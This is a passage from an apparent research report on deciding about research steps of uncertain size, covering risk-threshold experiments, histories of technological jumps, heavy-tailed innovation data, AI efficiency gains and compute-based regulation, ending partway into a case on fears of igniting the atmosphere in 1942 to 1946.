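Schulz, Huys and colleagues (2016), in *Better safe than sorry*, asked 61 online workers to look for high scores on a hidden curve. In each block of the game, participants had up to ten turns to pick one of 21 positions along a line, and each pick earned the score at that position with random noise added. Nearby positions had similar scores, and participants knew one safe position at the start. Any score below a red line ended the block, and on average half of the positions had scores below it. Participants earned $1 plus a bonus of up to $1 that rose with their total score.

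Participants scored higher and lasted longer than they would have by choosing at random. In the model that best fitted their choices, they first ruled out positions that seemed unsafe, then looked for the highest score among the rest. They showed little interest in positions that might have revealed new safe areas, and mostly stayed close to where they started. This may have been sensible, because they had only ten turns in which to benefit from exploring.

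In a second experiment, 62 people searched a grid of 441 positions. In five of the ten blocks, a score below 50 ended the block. The best-fitting model needed only one factor, the probability of scoring above 50. That probability also influenced choices in the five blocks where low scores were safe, though less strongly. Schulz and colleagues suggest that participants carried the habit over from the dangerous blocks. Positions likely to score above 50 also tended to bring higher rewards, so the habit was still partly useful.

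These participants were in effect applying a probability cut-off, but in the dangerous blocks they lasted no longer than people choosing at random would have. How well a cut-off protects people depends on how accurate their probability estimates are, and the grid was much harder to learn than the line.

### Pumping a balloon

The Balloon Analogue Risk Task, which Lejuez and colleagues designed in 2002 to measure risk-taking, resembles a series of research steps. In *Wait and See or Take Preventive Action?*, Tan and Basten describe its rules. Each pump inflates a balloon a little further and adds money to a temporary bank. A player can stop and collect the money, but loses all of it if the balloon bursts first. Nobody tells the player how likely a burst is.

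Suppose each pump adds 5 cents and the balloon is equally likely to burst on any pump from the 1st to the 100th. A player who plans to stop after 50 pumps earns $1.25 a balloon on average, which is the highest average possible. Players who plan to stop after 25 or 75 pumps both average about 94 cents, but the one who plans on 75 bursts three times as many balloons. Average earnings therefore don't show whether a player is timid or reckless.

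The number of pumps is also hard to interpret. Someone who stops after 20 may dislike risk or may think the balloon is weak. An experimenter has to tell players the odds to separate these two explanations.

### Too early for small losses, too late for large ones

Tan and Basten ran an experiment with 180 students at a Chinese university. Each student ran an imaginary machine that earned 1 yuan per stage. Its chance of failing rose by a random amount at every stage, and the student could see the current chance. The student could then pay 1 yuan to end the round safely, or wait and risk a failure, which ended the round with a loss of 4, 6 or 10 yuan, depending on the student's group. Everyone played 20 rounds, and students earned about 51 yuan on average for the hour.

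A player maximizes their average earnings by paying when the chance of failure exceeds 1 divided by the loss. The table compares this policy with what the students did. The chance of failure rose by at most 5 percentage points per stage in these groups.

| Loss from a failure | Best chance at which to stop | Average chance at which students stopped | Rounds ending in failure | Same, under the best policy |
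|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 yuan | 25 percent | 17 percent | 54 percent | 72 percent |
| 6 yuan | 17 percent | 16 percent | 45 percent | 43 percent |
| 10 yuan | 10 percent | 15 percent | 40 percent | 18 percent |

The students stopped at nearly the same chance of failure whatever they stood to lose, as if they were using a fixed probability cut-off. As a result, compared with the best policy, they stopped too early when the loss was small and too late when it was large. Risk aversion could explain the early stopping but not the late stopping, because it would have made students stop too early even when they faced the largest loss.

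The students accepted a higher chance of failure when it could rise faster, although the speed should not have affected their choice. In two more groups, with the loss at 4 yuan, the chance of failure could rise by up to 10 or 15 percentage points per stage. The best stopping point was still 25 percent, but the average stopping point rose from 17 percent in the slowest group to 24 and 27 percent in the faster ones. If research boards behave similarly, they will accept more danger in a field that is moving quickly.

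Tan and Basten trace both errors to the number of decisions a player has made. The chance of failure that students would tolerate fell over the first four to six stages of a round and then rose again. A follow-up with 49 participants isolated this effect by keeping the chance of failure at 10 percent throughout, with a loss of 4 or 6 yuan. Paying to stop was never worthwhile, yet participants paid in 276 of 980 rounds, most often after several safe stages. Of the explanations they tested, anticipated regret fitted the main experiment best, with loss aversion and distorted probabilities also contributing.

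Experts may make these errors too. When 39 researchers and practitioners in machine maintenance played the game at a workshop, without pay, the speed of deterioration significantly affected when they acted, but the size of the loss again did not. Each group had only seven or eight people, so a moderate effect of the loss could easily have gone undetected.

### When a group shares the danger point

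A director who works alone bears the whole loss from a mistake, at least in these games. Several laboratories or countries that share a danger point also have to trust one another. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how uncertain the danger point can be before that trust breaks down.

Five hundred German students played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, so a group that contributed too few would pass the danger point, and each member would lose €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding.

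The number of chips needed was 150 on average in every version of the game. Ten groups played each version.

| Chips needed | Groups that avoided disaster | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98 percent |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of at least 30 percent | 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | none | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46 percent |
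| 100 to 200 | none for certain, one with a 7 percent chance | 18 percent |

A small increase in uncertainty, from a range of 10 chips to 20, was enough to end cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted that cooperation would break down between those two ranges. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. With a 10-chip range, if the rest of the group does its part, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. With a 20-chip range, the same chip is worth only €0.75 to the buyer, though €7.50 to the group. The break-even width is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

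In the wider ranges, contributing less was in each student's own interest, so the students could fail without misjudging anything. Better information about the danger would help only if it narrowed the range enough. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that countries otherwise need a way to enforce restraint, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

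### Warnings that arrive halfway

In practice, people may learn more about a danger point while they are already moving towards it. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 per round. If the group's total fell short of the danger point, everyone lost 90 percent of what they had left.

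Some groups knew that they needed $120. Others knew only that the figure was between $0 and $240, and some of these received a surprise warning after round five. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 had no effect. One that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 raised contributions compared with groups that had no warning. It also more than doubled the share of groups that avoided disaster, but this increase was not statistically reliable.

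That warning confirmed the average that players already expected. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested what happens when players learn that the danger is closer than they thought. They recruited 750 online participants, in groups of five, and gave each player 40 tokens worth £0.50 apiece. The other rules were much the same. Groups at first believed they needed between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, some learned that they needed between 135 and 165, and others between 145 and 155.

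Both warnings made groups contribute much more, but few groups reached 150 tokens. With the less precise warning, 28 percent did, the same share as among groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. With the more precise warning, 36 percent did, not a significant improvement. Only 64 percent of groups succeeded even when they knew from the start that they needed exactly 150, whereas every group that needed exactly 100 succeeded.

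Timing made the task harder. By the halfway point, a typical group had contributed about 60 tokens, as predicted, and needed about 90 more to reach 150. The rules allowed at most 100 in the remaining rounds, so nearly everyone had to contribute the maximum in nearly every round. In the earlier worked example, a warning 5 units before the danger point removed the risk because one laboratory could simply stop, but a group that needs time to change course needs a longer warning.

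### Cautious people, dangerous totals

Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2019) found in *Collective Risk-Taking in the Commons* that choosing cautious people may not be enough for a funder to avoid these problems. They had 216 participants in Bern and Abu Dhabi play in groups of three. Each player claimed part of a resource that contained either 18 or 24 units, and everyone knew the chance of each. If the claims added up to more than the resource contained, all three got nothing. Players changed groups after each of the ten rounds, were paid for three rounds chosen at random, and earned about $30 on average.

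Claims that total 18 are always safe, while claims that total 24 succeed only if the resource is large. When the chance of a large resource is 70 percent, three claims of 6 are better for everyone than three claims of 8, because a 70 percent chance of 8 is worth only 5.6 on average. But if two players have claimed 8 each, the third can have either 2 for certain or a 70 percent chance of 8, and even a fairly risk-averse person would take the gamble. The same person might well claim 6 if the other two had claimed 6 each. Either pattern can sustain itself, and caution alone does not determine which one a group falls into.

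| Chance that the resource is large | Groups claiming 18 in total | Groups claiming 24 in total | Groups claiming another total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 65 percent | 5 percent | 30 percent |
| 50 percent | 38 percent | 12 percent | 51 percent |
| 70 percent | 10 percent | 18 percent | 72 percent |
| 90 percent | 1 percent | 58 percent | 41 percent |
| 99 percent | 0 percent | 79 percent | 21 percent |

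Bochet and colleagues also measured each participant's risk aversion with a separate set of gambles, and found no relation between risk aversion and whether people played cautiously or dangerously. Coordination was worst at 70 percent, where both patterns were plausible, and might have improved with more than ten rounds.

In the resource games described so far, players knew the odds and could reason about them. Uncertainty itself also seems to bias people's estimates upward. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) recounts earlier experiments in which the less certain people were about the size of a resource, the more they overestimated it and the more they took. Possible explanations are that people think a more spread-out distribution has a higher average, that they are optimistic, or that they are self-interested. In research, the equivalent mistake would be to assume that a poorly understood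 danger point is far away.

### From small stakes to large ones

The small stakes limit all of these results, especially those from the group games. In Barrett and Dannenberg's calculation, the break-even width, which is the widest range of uncertainty at which cooperation can hold, grows in proportion to the loss. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, that width would have been about 158 chips, and cooperation could have held in every version they tested. The experiment supports the idea that cooperation breaks down when the range is wide enough, but it gives no reason to expect the breakdown at the same width when lives are at stake.

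Participants also knew more than most researchers do, because they were told that a danger point existed and usually its range or the exact odds. In the group games they chose the exact size of their steps, so those games did not test what happens when a laboratory plans a small advance and gets a large one. Tan and Basten's machine came closer, because its danger rose by an unpredictable amount. When Tan and Basten repeated the experiment with 150 students and fixed, announced increases, the same errors appeared, so uncertainty about the next increase was not the main cause.

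Failure in these experiments cost participants some money and ended a round or a game. Most of them could then try again, and nobody outside the laboratory was harmed. People might be more careful with a virus than with an imaginary machine, or less careful if most of the harm would fall on strangers.

The experiments suggest which errors a rule should guard against, but they can't settle how much risk a society should accept, because they only describe behaviour. Before a project starts, a board could write down how its risk limit falls as the possible loss grows, so that members don't apply one familiar percentage to every danger or relax the limit when progress is fast. If several laboratories share a danger point, pledges are a weak safeguard while its location is very uncertain. An enforceable limit would have to be in place early enough for every laboratory to slow down.

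## Records of how large past advances were, and whether small projects made small ones

To use any of the rules above, a safety board needs an estimate of how often research takes a large step. Experimenters told most of their players the odds, but a real board has only the record of past advances. Researchers have compiled that record by measuring how far each advance departed from the earlier trend and by estimating what each was worth.

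### Counting jumps in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including bridge spans, ship sizes, chess programs and the strength of explosives. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, then investigated those for which they could find data. The suggestions came from friends, strangers who answered a bounty, and image searches for abrupt graphs.

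The researchers converted the gain from each new record into years of progress on the earlier trend, usually a straight line or an exponential curve, and subtracted the years that had passed. Suppose a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year, was 600 five years ago and is 800 now. The rise of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years. This method counts no jump if a field makes no progress for a century and then returns to its earlier trend all at once, although a safety board might be just as unprepared for that advance.

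The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were at least a hundred years. Many came from sparse or erratic data, where almost any new point could have looked surprising. They therefore judged which jumps clearly broke an established trend and called those "robust". Fourteen of the robust jumps were at least a hundred years, and ten events caused them.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
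|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | more than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
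| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A copper-oxide superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

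About 32 percent of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. On average, these jumps made up 1.4 percent of the new data points in a trend but 14 percent of its total progress.

The 1.4 percent figure is the rate of jumps per record, but a board would want to know the rate per project. That rate is lower because most projects never set a record, though nobody has counted the failures behind each success. If one project in a hundred sets a record, a rate of 1.4 percent per record is 0.014 percent per project.

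AI Impacts had judged jumps of more than about ten years of progress to be rare, based on around five verified examples. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a larger survey made jumps look more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

### What selection does to the rate

The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their 32 percent figure is weak evidence about a typical technology. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound.

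In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled for other purposes. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24 percent of the list. He guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, robust jump. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent, a quarter of the rate in the survey.

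There is some evidence for Sempere's guess of one third. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts survey noted that it had covered seven of the technologies Sempere considered plausible big jumps, and had confirmed three. But entries such as "robotics" cover many separate technologies, and a jump somewhere in robotics is more likely than a jump in any one part of it. Sempere also relied on quick readings and his own judgment, so 8 percent is a rough figure. He estimates that a technology that jumps at all has about a 1 percent chance of doing so in any given year, which makes the chance for an arbitrary technology about 0.1 percent a year.

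Another commenter objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight and archival work, a historian can find a smooth curve behind almost any event, because a few specialists were tracking some measure as it rose. The event could still have been sudden for everyone else. Sempere replied that he had counted rapid progress as a jump even when it went through several versions, as radar did during the Second World War. The objection is still relevant to a safety board, which has to react to a jump and may not have been tracking the right measure.

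AI Impacts also found that jumps were much more common in trends that measured one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. These 16 trends had 73 of the 88 jumps, an average of 4.6 each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Nuclear weapons produced a jump in energy per weight equal to thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. A board that looked only at cost-effectiveness might have seen nothing unusual in 1945, so a board needs to watch the particular feature that could do harm.

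A jump may also be followed by faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year until 1986, when researchers found a new family that worked at around 30 kelvin. A year later a related material worked above 90 kelvin, and afterwards the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. A director who has just seen an unexpectedly large step therefore has reason to expect larger next steps than the old trend suggests.

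Physicists had also understood the Nobel-winning theory of 1957 to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. A safety case that relied on that limit would have failed in 1987 because the theory did not apply to the new superconductors.

### What inventions were worth

Economists usually measure an innovation by the money it earned or by how often later patents cited it. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top tenth of each sample accounted for between 48 and 93 percent of total returns. If returns followed an exponential distribution, the top tenth would account for about 33 percent. They concluded that a funder often has to support many projects to be fairly confident of a notable success, and that the total return on even a large portfolio still varies a lot. The same holds when the rare outcome is harmful,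 so a funder can't assume that the harms from a hundred dangerous projects will average out.

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, found that a lognormal distribution usually fitted the rewards best. In this distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, and the tail is heavier than an exponential's but thinner than a Pareto's.

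Distributions like this arise when several factors multiply. A project may need a good idea, capable staff, enough equipment and good timing, and a serious lack of any one can spoil the result. Suppose a result is the product of ten independent factors, each with an even chance of being 0.5 or 1.5. The average result is 1. With five factors at each value, the result is 0.24, but about one project in 90 exceeds 10, and one in 1,024 reaches about 58. If the ten factors were added instead, the best result would be only 1.5 times the average. Google DeepMind's argument that large jumps should be rare treats progress as a sum of many streams, so it is weakest in fields where the contributions multiply.

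Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, agreed that the distributions of innovation size look roughly lognormal overall, but argued that their upper tails are heavier than a lognormal's. They used European and American patent citations, citations to patents on CT scanners, patent holders' own valuations in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and Harvard University's income from patent licences. For each dataset they estimated a *tail index*, α. Far out in the tail, the chance of exceeding a size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

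| Measure of an invention | Tail index | Doubling the size divides the chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Patent citations | 3 to 5 | 8 to 32 |
| Financial returns | 0.6 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 |

The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the average is infinite too if α is 1 or less. In the second case, the average of a growing sample tends to keep rising as rare, very large advances enter it. If a board used such data to calculate the expected size of a step, its answer would depend mostly on whether the sample happened to include one of these advances.

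Neither financial returns nor citations measure how far a capability advanced. A small technical improvement can earn a lot of money in a large market, so financial returns probably have a heavier tail than technical advances do. Citations are closer to a measure of technical influence, but they also depend on how many people work in the field. The range of possible values for the tail index α is therefore wide, and harm calculations are sensitive to which value is used. If harm grows with the square of step size, the expected harm is finite when α is between 3 and 5, but infinite when α is 1 or less, unless something limits the harm.

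All the measures had tails heavier than an exponential. This supports a weaker conclusion, that a board should not assume a thin tail just because most projects in a field have produced modest results.

### Jumps that come from the yardstick

Some jumps in the AI Impacts survey occurred because the measure did not register progress until it passed a minimum. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903, but none counted towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first successful flight, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

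Ballistic missiles show the same effect in a stricter form. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to arrive had to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace notes that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this. A board may get useful warning of such a jump from a separate trend that hasn't yet reached the required minimum.

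An advance that is a large jump on one measure may also not be one on another. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to describe earlier progress. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth was accelerating along the hyperbola that warships seemed to follow.

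AI tests that give credit only for a complete answer can make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose an answer has ten independent parts and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right 80 percent of the time scores 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If its accuracy on each part rises to 95 percent, its score rises to about 60 percent.

Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, worked out how such a rule delays visible success. Suppose a model's chance of error on one part is *a*/λ^α, where λ is its scale and α here measures how quickly errors fall. It reaches a target accuracy τ at the scale

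λ = (*a*/(1 − τ))^(1/α)

If an answer has *k* parts and all must be right, reaching the same target takes about *k*^(1/α) times the scale needed for a single part. With ten parts, that is ten times the scale if errors halve whenever scale doubles (α = 1), and a hundred times if errors halve only when scale quadruples (α = 1/2). Alpay and Alakkad also tested weak to middling language models on a task with several parts. The all-or-nothing score stayed near zero until a single model succeeded, while a score that gave partial credit rose smoothly. They don't claim that every jump on a benchmark is an artefact.

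GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, shows how much the choice of test can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the best AI score at 0.5 percent when the test was released in March. Less than six months later, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 percent under its standard conditions. On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 percent with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

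On the broader Epoch Capabilities Index, Astra was close to the trend. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it at 167 points, compared with 150 for GPT-5 about thirteen months earlier. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, and the usual rate since September 2024 had been about 14.

Even the rise on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to call a jump by AI Impacts' method, which requires at least two earlier points. Another model, Claude Opus 5, had scored 30 percent in late July. Extending a straight line through the March and July scores puts Astra only about three months ahead of the trend. The first rise, from almost nothing to 30 percent, had no earlier trend to compare it with.

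A jump can matter even if it comes from how progress is measured. If an attack needs ten successful steps, an attacker whose success rate on each step rises from 80 to 95 percent becomes more than five times as likely to complete it. An all-or-nothing score tracks that danger, while scores on the separate steps give an earlier warning. A smooth index makes it harder to tell which gains matter. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* says that steady lines often continue for another year or two, but that the line doesn't show which height corresponds to an important event in the world.

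### The chance that a small project takes a large step

Funders often review large projects closely and let small ones through. This is reasonable if a small project is very unlikely to produce a large advance, which depends on how quickly the probability of an advance falls as its size increases.

Suppose a step of more than 100 units would be dangerous. A small project's typical step is 1 unit, and a project ten times its scale has a typical step of 10 units. "Typical" means the average for the exponential distribution and the minimum for the Pareto distributions. The last column shows the chance that at least one of ten small projects takes a dangerous step. Together, those ten might cost as much as the large project.

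| Distribution of step size | One small project | One large project | Ten small projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 × 10^−44 | 0.005 percent | 4 × 10^−43 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 0.1 percent | 3.2 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Pareto, exponent 0.7 | 4 percent | 20 percent | 33 percent |

Under the exponential distribution, the board can safely ignore small projects. Under the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, the large project is still 32 times as likely as a small one to produce a dangerous step, but the small one's chance is 1 in 1,000, which no board should treat as zero. The last row uses the exponent that Silverberg and Verspagen (2004) estimated for financial returns in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, an earlier version of their paper. With a tail that heavy, splitting the money among ten small projects makes a dangerous step more likely than spending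 it all on one large project.

For a Pareto distribution with exponent α, making a project ten times as large multiplies its chance of a very large step by about 10^α. A large project therefore carries more tail risk than the same money spread over small ones if α is above 1, and less if α is below 1.

The calculation assumes that step size grows in proportion to the scale of the project, but there is little evidence about this. Clancy's *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation* describes a study in which Josh Lerner counted new products and services from banks and other financial firms, as reported in the *Wall Street Journal*. Innovation rose less than in proportion to the size of the firm, as other researchers had found with patents. If the same were true of projects, small ones would produce more than their share of advances. However, a large firm may run many small projects, and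 the study counted innovations without measuring how large an advance each one was.

The ten events that caused AI Impacts' large, robust jumps include a pyramid, an enormous ship, a long bridge and the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The list is weak evidence that large projects are the main danger, because several of the records were for physical size, so only something big could have broken them. Another of the ten was a superconductor, a new material that a laboratory could make without building anything huge. The Australian mousepox experiment also began as a modest project, to make mice infertile, and unexpectedly produced a far deadlier virus.

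Small projects are also numerous. If each of ten thousand independent projects has a chance of 1 in 100,000 of taking a dangerous step, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 = 9.5 percent

Ten large projects with a 0.5 percent chance each would have a combined chance of only 4.9 percent. A board that reviewed only the large projects would miss about two thirds of the total danger in this example. A risk budget would have to include the small projects as a group, even if the board never reviewed them individually.

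The total danger from small projects doesn't by itself show that the board should review them all. Suppose one small project in 100,000 would take a dangerous step, and a reviewer could recognise 90 percent of such projects but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 projects, the reviewer would stop about 1,000 harmless ones to catch 0.9 dangerous ones on average. Even before counting the cost of the reviews, this is worthwhile only if a dangerous step does more than about 1,100 times as much harm as an ordinary project does good. A step that caused an epidemic or a nuclear accident could easily do that much harm, but a dangerous step in most other research would not. A real reviewer would probably also be less accurate than this.

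### Which advances made AI more efficient

AI research gives some direct evidence about the size of individual advances. Researchers call an improvement algorithmic when it lets a developer reach the same performance with less computing power. An earlier estimate was that these improvements together reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They removed important innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency the models lost. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from the published literature that others added less than another tenfold. Together these make less than a hundredfold, far short of the full gain.

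Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one item at a time. The transformer's advantage grew as both were given more computing power, while many other innovations helped about equally at every scale the researchers tested. After extrapolating to larger models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of which came from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

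These results fit a heavy-tailed distribution, in which one advance matters more than all the others together. Developers took years to build models large enough to get the transformer's full benefit, so the results don't show that AI improved suddenly when the transformer appeared. The largest figures also depend on extrapolation beyond the models the researchers trained.

The project that introduced the transformer was small by later standards. For *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight processors. They estimated that this took 2.3 × 10^19 arithmetic operations.

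A small project can therefore find a method whose main effect appears only when somebody else scales it up. Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the existing one in a small test, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. At ten million times the scale of the test, it is 256 times as efficient. A board that looked only at the test would see a modest step. It would learn more by asking for results at several scales, since two methods with the same advantage in one small test can differ greatly at the scale where people use them.

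The same findings are somewhat reassuring about small models. If the largest gains depend on scale, algorithms for small models have improved much more slowly than the headline figure suggests, and people with little computing power get only a small part of the benefit.

### Keeping an unexpected advance private

People concerned about the dangers of AI have argued online about whether beginners should avoid work that could make AI more capable. One side says beginners have little to worry about, because most new ideas in machine learning fail, and a researcher who does make an important advance can choose not to publish it. It also says that people learn by trying new ideas. Some also argue that one doctoral student leaving the field would barely delay AI.

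Critics of that last argument point out that almost any individual's effect is close to zero, including that of someone working on safety. The comparison that matters is between the work's expected benefit and its expected harm. The example of ten thousand small projects shows why, because the researchers on each one could truthfully call its risk negligible.

Some people worry that a small early advance will grow into a large one because later research builds on it. If capability grows exponentially, the gap in capability does widen, but the gap in time stays the same. Suppose capability doubles every year and a researcher suddenly adds 10 percent. Every later milestone then arrives about seven weeks earlier, whether it was one year away or ten. The time gap could widen if each advance also sped up the growth rate.

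Secrecy helps only if the researcher recognises the advance, which is difficult when a method looks modest in a small test and becomes important at scale. Secrecy also requires restraint from everyone who makes the same discovery. As in the unilateralist's curse, it takes only one of several teams to release a dangerous method, although here the teams may all know the method is dangerous and still differ in how well they resist fame or money.

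Withholding a paper can't contain every danger. A virus can infect somebody in the laboratory before the researcher decides not to publish. Withholding is a better safeguard for AI methods that do harm only after somebody scales them up, because the discoverer has some time to prevent that larger step.

### Exempting projects by computing power

Regulators who want to leave small AI projects alone can use computing power as a measure of size. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable.

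Computing power has practical advantages over an estimate of risk. A developer can calculate it before training starts, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists. Large training runs also need many specialised chips, which are hard to hide. The record of AI progress supports the assumption that the strongest models take a great deal of computation.

The measure becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needed 10^25 operations needs only about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, so a figure fixed at 10^25 no longer covers it. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this happens at different speeds for large and small models. A regulator would have to measure efficiency at scales near the figure it uses, since an average over all scales could be far too high or too low.

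A more serious gap is that limits on training can miss research that produces a method rather than a powerful model. The original transformer was trained with less than one four-hundred-thousandth of the computation at which the European presumption applies. Any limit low enough to catch that project would also have caught a vast amount of ordinary work. A limit could have applied later, when developers scaled the method up.

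In 2025, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, proposed restricting both large training runs and some AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking AI chips. They would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, however little computing power it uses.

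The case for the second restriction is strong if a small project might find a method that makes the limit on training useless. But the second restriction is much harder to enforce than the first. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but developing an idea may take only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Someone would also have to decide which topics are dangerous before anyone knows the results. The reviewer in the earlier example stopped about 1,100 harmless projects for each dangerous one, and a real official would probably make more mistakes.

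How well a limit on computing power works without restrictions on research depends on the scale at which harm begins. If a method is dangerous only in a very large model, regulators can let small projects proceed and review the decision to scale up, provided they measure how the method's advantage grows with scale. If a method could make a small model dangerous, reviewing large training runs would come too late. The same distinction applies outside AI, where a small superconducting sample does no harm until somebody builds something with it, but a small sample of a virus can spread without anyone deciding to enlarge the experiment.

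## Case reports of decisions about steps of uncertain size

Records of past advances describe how large each step turned out to be, but they contain little about what the people in charge expected, how they judged the chance of something much larger, or why they went ahead. This section therefore covers five individual decisions, two from nuclear weapons research and one each from particle physics, virology and AI.

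### Igniting the atmosphere, 1942 to 1946

In 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so the heat of a bomb might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* contains the transcript of a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to run the Los Alamos laboratory, reported this concern to his superior, Arthur Compton.

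The physicists were trying to build a bomb as powerful as thousands of tons of TNT. If the air ignited, only the supply of nitrogen would limit the explosion. But at the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, Bethe worried that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would fail and the explosion would be too small.

The physicists judged the danger by comparing how fast fusing nitrogen heats the air with how fast hot air loses energy as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a report in 1946, a year after the test. Where they lacked data, they chose the assumption that made ignition most likely, such as that nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they touched. Even so, the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. The narrowest margin was about 1.6 to 1, at roughly 100 billion degrees. Inside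 Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that only bombs far larger than those under consideration could heat the air that much.

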